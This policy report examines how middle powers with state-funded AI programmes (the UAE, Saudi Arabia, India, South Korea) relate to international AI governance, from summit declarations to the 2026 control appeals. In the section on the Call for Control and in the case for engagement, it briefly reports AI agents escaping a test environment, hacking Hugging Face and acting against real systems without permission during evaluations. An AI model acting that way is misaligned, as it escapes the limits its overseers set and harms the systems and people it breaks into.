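# How middle powers with state-backed AI programmes are brought into international AI governance

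## Which states are these, and what have they built?

International AI governance consists of the declarations, laws, supply agreements and testing bodies that governments use to try to steer how companies and other states build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns the United States and China, where companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Other governments now pay for large AI programmes of their own, including those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea. These four states fund developers, buy or host advanced chips, and in several cases let anyone download the models. None of them makes the world's best models, but each has some influence over where data centres are built, which models its citizens use and which rules developers follow.

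### Terms

In this debate, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough money, market or regional influence to affect how others build, use or regulate AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Some rank states by military and material strength, others by their conduct in multilateral bodies or by how their diplomats describe them. Writers on AI often mean the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. Schwab and colleagues reject that test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. They instead count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy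 models there. Under this definition, South Korea would stop being a middle power if a Korean company trained a frontier model, even though others would have just as much reason to negotiate with it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A general-purpose AI model, a term from the European Union's AI Act, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which states host a frontier developer, and by outside estimates both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below it.

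Training produces weights, the numbers that make a model work. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its developer usually keeps the training data and code private.

A state-backed AI programme is AI development that a government funds, owns or directs, whether through a ministry, a state company, a sovereign wealth fund or a public university. The usual aim is sovereign AI, meaning the ability to develop, run and direct AI on the state's own terms, without the risk that another state could take that ability away. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, since a country can be strong in data centres and weak in chips, and concludes that even the most capable middle powers cannot achieve it fully. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US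 and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets a looser standard, that a state needs enough influence over AI to use it in line with national interests. It recommends four routes: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling sovereignty with other states, or hedging by buying from several countries.

Two researchers at the consultancy Accenture have tried to put the idea into algebra. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, score a state from 0 to 1 on data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N, meaning local languages and values), and take a weighted sum:

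S = w<sub>D</sub>D + w<sub>C</sub>C + w<sub>M</sub>M + w<sub>N</sub>N

Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. Control over models gets an extra term:

M = min{1, 1 − e<sup>−ax</sup> + θDC}

Here x is direct spending on models, a measures how well the country turns money into capability, and θ is the size of the boost from having data and chips together. Singh and Sengupta conclude that a state will struggle to control its models if either data or compute lags. Their formula supports a weaker claim. If C is zero, the last term vanishes, but M still approaches 1 as x grows, so on paper a rich state can make up for a total lack of chips by spending more. No real state can do that, and their conclusion is still sound. The four programmes differ considerably in how they get their hardware.

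### Four programmes

Three Abu Dhabi organisations run most of the Emirati programme. G42 builds infrastructure and invests. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 is a commercial company, but its investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, so it is understandable that Joshi calls it state-owned in one passage and private in another. The Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of a government council, makes the Falcon models, which Joshi wrongly credits to G42. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models at its Institute of Foundation Models.

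The Falcon line has shifted towards small models for local use. In October 2026 the institute launched Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that it scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of Emirati expressions, heritage and poetry, ahead of every open Arabic or multilingual model in the comparison. Users reach it through the institute's chat platform. The institute released a speech model and a document-reading model on the same day. In *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, Hakim Hacid, the chief researcher at the centre responsible, presented the Falcon family as proof that a country can develop advanced AI without vast computing resources. That is true of dialect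 and transcription, but this approach is not a route to frontier models, and the institute does not seem to be offering it as one.

K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI released on 3 September 2026, is the more ambitious effort. Its six models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parameters, about 23 billion, for each fragment of text. The family stands out for how much the university released with it. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 intermediate checkpoints (snapshots of the models during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories, nearly all under a licence that permits commercial use. Eric Xing, who founded the institute, told Reuters that the release was meant to show policymakers that openness and competitive performance can go together (carried by The Express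 Tribune as *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). MBZUAI (2026) calls the models the largest fully open ones in history. Several Chinese open-weight models are much bigger, but they are not fully open because their developers have not published the data.

The largest Emirati investment is in data centres and electricity. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power capacity for AI computing. By that November, a data centre for Stargate, the infrastructure project led by OpenAI, was under construction there. An Nvidia B200 chip draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so five gigawatts could run about 2.5 million of them. The chips are American and can be exported to the UAE only with a licence from the US government.

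In *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) give the UAE 17.5 points out of 25 for AI readiness. This places it in their "advanced" band, one below "frontier". They credit the country's state direction and sovereign capital but think less of its supply of talent. One index they cite ranks it twenty-second of twenty-four for concentration of AI talent, and 89% of the population are expatriates. They also record that Iran threatened the country's AI infrastructure during the conflict that began in February 2026. Google supported the study and has a training partnership with the UAE, so the study's more favourable judgements deserve some caution.

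Saudi Arabia started later and has put much of its programme into one company. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud services and develop Arabic models. That month Nvidia agreed to supply it with 18,000 chips. Humain's ALLaM models began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which leads national AI strategy. In 2025 developers could download a 7-billion-parameter version, and a 34-billion-parameter version ran Humain's chat application. Singh and Sengupta group the kingdom with the UAE as states whose budgets hardly limit them. In their model, such a state should invest in data and compute together and stay open to foreign partners, with some guardrails.

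India has to be more careful with money. In 2024 its government launched the IndiaAI Mission, which mainly provides a shared pool of chips for Indian developers and also supports models in Indian languages. The best known of these developers is Sarvam AI, a private start-up with government support that aims to cover all twenty-two of the country's national languages. Joshi describes how rural patients use its technology to book appointments and consult doctors over WhatsApp on slow connections. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 and 105 billion parameters and said it would open their weights. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also works on models for Indian languages.

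On the sidelines of that summit, G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build a supercomputer in India. It uses Emirati money and American chips but is subject to Indian rules, including a requirement to store data inside the country. Joshi offers this as a model of "managed interdependence". One might also see it as two middle powers depending on the same American chips, which neither can replace if the supply stops.

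South Korea runs a contest in which the Ministry of Science and ICT supplies Nvidia chips to teams of companies, scores their models at intervals, and drops the weakest team. It began with five teams in 2025. On 18 August 2026 the ministry kept the teams of LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and cut Motif Technologies, a start-up, despite Motif's strong results on global benchmarks, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Motif then asked for the detailed scores, and the other teams agreed to their publication. 최, 안 and 서 (2026) give the totals out of 100 in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*: SK Telecom 70.6, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8. Benchmarks made up 40 of the points, expert judgement 35 and user trials 25. Motif came first on the benchmarks, with 24.6, and last with both the experts and the users.

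The ministry evidently looked beyond raw capability. It gave industrial uptake more weight in the experts' marks for this round, according to Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…한국 AI 글로벌 3위*, and the panel praised Upstage for running its model on a Korean-made processor and SK Telecom for putting its model into defence and manufacturing. The official reason for the exercise, which vice minister Ryu Je-myung gave in OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, was that South Korea needed its own high-performance models for security and economic sovereignty, because competition among powerful models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the Chinese Kimi K3 was heating up and states were starting to restrict exports.

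| State | Public money | Chips and sites | Developers and their owners | Recent models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reported $148 billion at home and abroad, from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 | Five-gigawatt campus, announced May 2025 | G42 (commercial, part sovereign fund); Technology Innovation Institute (government); MBZUAI (university) | K2 Horizon, up to 375 billion parameters (September 2026); Falcon-Emirati, 7 billion (October 2026) | K2 Horizon open, with data and code; Falcon-Emirati offered on a chat platform |
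| Saudi Arabia | Capital from the Public Investment Fund, since May 2025 | 18,000 Nvidia chips, agreed May 2025 | Humain (sovereign fund) | ALLaM, 7 and 34 billion (2025) | Smaller version open |
| India | Rs 10,000 crore, about $1.14 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission (launched 2024) | 38,000 graphics processors (early 2026) | Sarvam AI (private); BharatGen (public consortium) | Sarvam, 30 and 105 billion (February 2026) | Sarvam promised open weights |
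| South Korea | Support in the form of chips | 768 Nvidia B200s (first half of 2026), rising to about 1,000 (second half) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and, until August 2026, Motif (all private) | A.X K2, 688 billion (July 2026); K-EXAONE 2.0, 750 billion; Solar Open 2; Motif 3 (all by August 2026) | A.X K2 and Motif 3 open |

The spending figures are hard to compare. Joshi's $148 billion for the UAE includes stakes in foreign companies and data centres in other countries. The Indian figure, from Singh and Sengupta, is the budget of a single government scheme. Joshi counts over $5.5 billion more in private capital that Indian firms in the sector have raised since 2024. Even so, these accounting differences are too small to explain the gap between the Gulf and the rest.

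The models in the table are also open to different degrees. SK Telecom put A.X K2 on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, on 29 July, according to Money Today (2026), and plans models with a trillion parameters or more. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* is on the same site. Neither release includes nearly as much data or as many checkpoints as MBZUAI published.

By comparison, France has a stronger developer and less state ownership. Mistral AI is a private company, and its Mistral Large 4, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is the best open-weight model from any of the countries discussed here on the most recent common test. Switzerland instead has a public model, Apertus, which its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Apertus has up to 70 billion parameters and, like K2, open data and code as well as open weights.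 No company owns it, and nobody in Switzerland has suggested that it competes with frontier models.

### How far behind are they?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, covering office work, programming, expert science and factual reliability. Its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models from late November 2026, gives the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46, Mistral Large 4 a score of 26 and MBZUAI's K2 Horizon a score of 18. The American start-up Reflection also scored 18, with a larger model than MBZUAI's. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 9, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2*. The strongest closed models, which nobody outside the companies can download, score higher than all of these.

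The developers report better results. *K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with four open-weight models from around the same time and reports first or second place on most tests of programming and of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with software tools. On one of these, Toolathlon-Verified, it scored 65.3, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and close to GPT-5.6 Luna. *K2-Horizon* also acknowledges that the model is weak at expert science, citing two tests, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. Versions of both count towards the Artificial Analysis index, which explains some of the difference. Newer releases explain some of it too, since the flagship was competitive in September but well behind its class before Christmas. One of the four rivals was GLM-5.2, and by November its successor, GLM-5.3, stood at 32 on the index.

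South Korea's ministry also reported that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world had narrowed from 19 points on the index in January 2026 to 16 in August. In January, GPT-5.2 led with 51 and the best Korean model scored 32. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63 and Motif 3 scored 47, according to *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Motif 3 ranked sixth among the world's open-weight models.

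Those scores come from an earlier version of the index, so they aren't comparable with the November ones. The change of tests matters a lot: A.X K2 scored at least 31 points in August and 9 in November, with no sign that the model had got worse. The August scores should also be discounted a little, because the index supplied 25 of the 100 points in the ministry's contest. The teams knew this in advance, which gave them a strong incentive to prepare for its tests. If they did, harder tests that nobody had prepared for would widen the gaps between scores. This is a guess, but it fits what happened to A.X K2.

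Points are a poor measure of the gap, and months may be a better one. Motif 3 scored 47 in August, four points below GPT-5.2's score in January. If the scale did not change between those dates, the best Korean model was somewhat more than seven months behind the best in the world. The November results suggest a longer lag for SK Telecom and MBZUAI.

Training compute gives a check that does not depend on anyone's choice of tests. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. MBZUAI trained its flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on about 1.9 trillion more of selected material:

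6 × (23.6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (17 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is about one fortieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The densest model in the family, with 32 billion parameters, all active, and 22 trillion tokens of initial training, took somewhat more computation, about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is still far below the threshold. The Korean allocation of a thousand B200 chips, running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, would perform about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and take three and a half years to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Teams can add their own chips, and better methods get more out of each operation. But state support on this scale is not enough to train a frontier model, which is presumably why the ministry is now discussing a new, much larger scheme to build a top-tier model.

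### What engagement means, and whether it is worth the trouble

Engaging such a state can mean at least three different things. Its government may join a body or sign a declaration, as it does at a summit or in a network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models). This usually requires little of the government and creates few binding obligations. The government may also accept conditions on a supply, such as guarding American chips in a particular way, which the supplier can enforce by stopping shipments. Or the state's companies may come under another jurisdiction's law because they sell there, regardless of what their own government has signed. A state can be heavily engaged in one of these ways and not at all in another. The UAE has moved its security standards closer to Washington's to obtain chips, according to Joshi, while its own AI charter is not binding on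 anyone, as Ray and colleagues note.

The case for including these states starts with the fact that a model can cause harm outside its developer's country. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but people may use the model to produce it in any country the model reaches. The same is true of help with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. If this can happen when specialists are in charge, neighbouring countries have reason to care about a developer in Abu Dhabi or Seoul with a smaller safety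 staff.

The other worry is that these states could catch up. Even a model that stays a year behind the leading ones will reach any given level of danger a year later, unless progress stops. The weights of K2 Horizon and A.X K2 are already public, so their developers' habits about what to release are forming now, while the models are weak enough that mistakes do little harm. Two of these states also have money on a scale that few private developers can match. They are short of chips and skilled people, but both can move between countries.

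Sceptics reply that attention is scarce and should go to the states with frontier developers. Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues examine, argues that domestic rules in middle powers never had more than a marginal effect on frontier developers and are now counterproductive. He says international instruments cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He expects states without a frontier developer to bear the disruption from AI and get few of the gains, and he thinks they should concentrate on how their own citizens and firms use it. Schwab and colleagues accept much of his description, but answer that middle powers can still build the mechanisms that international agreements need to work, even if they cannot write treaties that restrain the leading laboratories.

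Sceptics can also point to the November scores. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46, so a model that scores 18 or 9 adds very little to what they can do. This seems right for the national models of late 2026, and it would be hard to justify much diplomatic effort over K2 Horizon's weights alone. But the argument holds only while stronger models remain free to download, and Beijing and a few Chinese companies decide whether they do. If those companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the most capable open-weight models might well come from France, South Korea or the UAE.

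The argument also doesn't cover data centres. A five-gigawatt campus matters because of what its chips can run or train, and those chips will work as well for an American frontier model, or for a customer Washington never approved, as they do for Falcon. Even if K2 Horizon scored zero, it would matter just as much who guards the campus in Abu Dhabi, who may rent time on it, and who can switch it off.

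## What have they signed at AI summits and the United Nations?

Governments have held four international summits on AI since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a declaration, and the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea signed most of them. These declarations are not treaties, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty. They are still evidence of what a government will agree to in public, and diplomats often reuse their wording when they draft stronger agreements.

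The promises became vaguer between 2024 and early 2026. In the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, two smaller groups of states asked for much more, including mandatory testing and a new international institution. Of the four states, only the UAE was in either group at the start.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain hosted the first summit in November 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and all four of the states above. The UK government announced that the signatories had agreed that deliberate misuse of frontier AI, or a failure to control it, could create substantial risks. They planned mostly scientific work. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023) reports that governments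 would identify the risks they shared, study them and build up their own research and testing, while developers would be more open about what they were making.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. Leaders of ten states and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, but South Korea was the only one of the four to sign it. A day later, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all agreed to this statement, but China did not.

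The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley. They accepted that "severe risks could be posed" by a model that could give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also promised to identify thresholds, meaning levels of risk or capability at which a model becomes severely dangerous unless its developer adds safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. With an agreed threshold, officials can test a model and tell the developer whether it needs more safeguards before release. Of everything all four states have signed, this promise comes closest to a rule. Also at Seoul, the UK government announced safety commitments by 16 companies, and the leaders agreed to link their testing institutes in a network.

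The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds. A draft of its statement leaked shortly beforehand, and Transformer's *Leaked* reported that it contained neither thresholds nor a plan for setting them. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, complained that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The final statement, as quoted in ThePrint, lists safety as one of several subjects for "global reflection", along with gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

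The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a list of 58 states that signed. It includes South Korea, the UAE, China and India, which co-hosted the summit, but not Saudi Arabia. The United States refused to sign, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Britain also refused, and a spokesperson quoted by The Standard said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a better answer to the harder questions about national security.

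The organisers' attitude to catastrophic risk and Donald Trump's return to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit probably explain the decline better than the number of signatories does, although each new signatory is another government that can object to a sentence. The group that signed the ministerial statement at Seoul was almost the same size as the one at Bletchley, and it included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, yet it promised more. The thresholds then disappeared under a host that had signed both earlier texts. Having a middle power as host doesn't necessarily weaken a text either, since South Korea hosted the summit that produced the strongest one.

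### New Delhi

Wider membership had a clearer effect at the fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first held in a developing country, and its main subject was access to AI. The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, counted 86 countries. Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations, and later endorsements raised the total to 91. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France signed, as did Saudi Arabia, which had not signed in Paris.

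Only one of the declaration's seven areas, secure and trusted AI, is mainly about safety. The others are wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, social empowerment, science, workers' skills, and resilient and efficient systems. The signatories also supported open-source AI, which lets a country adapt systems that others have paid to build. This suited the host because Sarvam had promised to release its model weights openly.

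In New Delhi, the governments agreed on safety that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. They recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow for innovation. A developer could satisfy this wording without changing anything it does. Less than two years earlier, ministers from many of the same governments had named chemical and biological weapons and promised thresholds.

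The emphasis on access reflected a real need, even if it was also a way of avoiding the subject. A government with few chips and no trained evaluators cannot test a foreign model before its citizens start using it, even if it has signed every safety declaration. For much of Africa and South Asia that is the more immediate problem, but the declaration left it to voluntary initiatives too.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government then signed the summit's main text. It also signed a separate declaration with India promising an approach friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, called the main text "another round of generic voluntary promises". Because the United States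 had not signed in Paris, she took its signature this time as a sign that the industry had no objection to the text.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He wanted countries to build on them towards binding law.

Kak's reading of this text seems right. Kratsios could reject global governance and sign the declaration in the same week because the declaration doesn't govern anything. Russell's argument is about what happens after signing, and the record so far is mixed. Governments made a fairly specific promise about thresholds in May 2024 and had dropped it by February 2025, but Norway and Finland put thresholds back in when they looked for wording in September 2026.

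The next summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Switzerland and the UAE will co-chair it, and the UAE will host the 2028 summit. In a statement that WAM published in February, Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, described this as a chance to build bridges between nations and develop joint policies for responsible use, but did not mention testing or thresholds.

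Two summits in a row give one state a lot of influence. The Paris summit showed that a host can keep a risk out of the text if it thinks the risk is imaginary. A host could also put it back, and other governments have some grounds for asking the UAE to do so because its foreign minister has signed a call for mandatory testing. But hosts also like long lists of signatories, and the easiest way to keep the United States on the list is to repeat the voluntary language from New Delhi. That seems the more likely result in Geneva unless another serious incident happens first.

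### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has forty members. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. Members do not represent their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly had appointed the first forty by the end of the New Delhi summit.

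The panel summarises research, much as the UN's climate panel does. It writes an annual report and can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Under its mandate, its work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot demand access to a model, inspect a data centre or set a standard. Its first thematic brief came out in September 2026. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that António Guterres, the Secretary-General, welcomed the brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier laboratories and safety institutes. He had good reason to ask, because companies do much of the relevant testing and decide how much of it to publish.

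The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting open to all UN members, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs write a summary, but the meeting cannot adopt rules. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said there that AI governance must put people at the centre, and asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process that includes companies, researchers and citizens' groups as well as governments.

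These powers are modest, but the panel could give governments an account of the evidence that no superpower has written, which the summits have not done. Few governments outside the richest can afford to evaluate frontier models themselves, so at present they mostly have to trust the developers or the British and American institutes. A credible summary from forty experts of many nationalities would give countries such as Kenya and Saudi Arabia another source, although it would not give them any way to act on what they learned.

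### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September several heads of AI companies called for slower development. On 21 September, at the start of the UN's annual gathering of leaders, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes the hacks and the calls for slower development as the background to it. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of a message from Støre, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*.

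The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, is short. The leaders made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
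3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand is oddly worded, because the leaders addressed it to companies when only a government can make a test mandatory. They did not promise to pass any laws. The second demand reflects New Delhi's concern with access, which may have helped to win over Kenya and South Africa. The third is the most ambitious, although it commits UN members only to exploring the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency, and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

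Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites in states that have accepted inspection by treaty, and its inspectors look for physical material, which they can weigh and seal. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and competent testers may disagree about what it can do. An AI agency could similarly count chips and visit data centres, but to know whether a model had crossed a capability threshold it would need access to the model, which would require the developer's cooperation or a law.

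Twenty-two people from twenty countries and the European Commission signed the appeal at its launch. Most were presidents or prime ministers, including those of Singapore, Kazakhstan and Kenya. The UAE, Bahrain and Türkiye signed through their foreign ministers. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, but at least Kazakhstan and the two Gulf states are also in Asia. The Jakarta Post noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea and Saudi Arabia were not on the launch list either. The appeal stayed open for others to join.

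Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his decision by saying that the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. The Emirati signature is more surprising, because the UAE cannot fill its data centres without American export licences, and only two days earlier Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. One guess is that the Emirati government thought signing a text with no obligations would not harm its relations with the United States. A similar guess about India's absence is that it stood to gain little from an appeal about control, since it had just hosted a summit about access and had its own new declaration with the Americans.

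Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". On 23 September Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for an early global framework based on consensus, although China had not signed the appeal. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, they agreed on a hotline for high-risk incidents and little else. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) quotes Trump's explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

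The Security Council can pass resolutions that every UN member must obey. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put proposals to it, including an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and after Kratsios's speech the United States seems unlikely to allow anything broader than a ban of that kind.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the climate convention. States that join a framework convention first accept general aims and a schedule of meetings, then negotiate specific duties in separate protocols. Reluctant states can join early because they take on few obligations at first, but the process is slow. Governments agreed the climate convention in 1992 and its first protocol with emission targets in 1997,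 and that protocol took effect only in 2005.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. He says the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. He may well be right about the EU and the United States, but his advice is less useful to Kenya or Singapore, which host no frontier developer and have far less power to punish one. According to the Wall Street Journal account, most of the signatories use frontier AI without building it. That helps explain why they want international rules and why they cannot make such rules work alone.

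### The Paris declaration of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron included companies in the next attempt. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, he hosted a meeting of about fifty people at the Élysée, most of whom joined by video. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the statement issued at the 2025 Paris summit, which Macron also hosted.

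The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society and research groups. It remains open to more signatories.

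The signatories first promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control over the models and their misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a public repository that could hold test methods and results. If they do this, it will help states that cannot run their own tests, because each developer currently reports in its own way, which makes comparison difficult.

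They also promised strict compliance, throughout a model's life, with safety standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This wording is stronger than any in the summit texts, but its effect depends on whether a country's authorities have set or recognised any standards.

The remaining commitments are for emergencies: the companies will give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes badly wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A developer can do this with a closed model that runs on its own servers. But Mistral and Hugging Face also distribute open weights, and no company can shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

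In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version of the same sentence leaves out verification. One office may simply have missed a late edit. But verification is what an inspection agency would do, and a cautious government would be most likely to strike out that word.

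CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration had no means of enforcement, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) observes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain and Japan, which took part in the meeting. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. G20 talks on AI would include India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, the three states that the autumn appeals had missed.

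None of the four states signed in Paris, and neither did any of the developers in their programmes. The nearest equivalents among the signatories are Mistral and Cohere, the leading developers of two middle powers, but both are private companies. Bahrain is the only Gulf state that joined both autumn texts, and it has no AI programme on the scale of its neighbours'.

| Text or body | Who joined | Absent | Does anything bind? |
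|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU, including all four states, the United States and China | | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, including all four states and the United States | China | No; ministers promised to identify risk thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 states, including India, South Korea, the UAE and China | Saudi Arabia, United States, Britain | No |
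| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries at first and 91 signatories later, including India, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China | | No; voluntary by its own terms |
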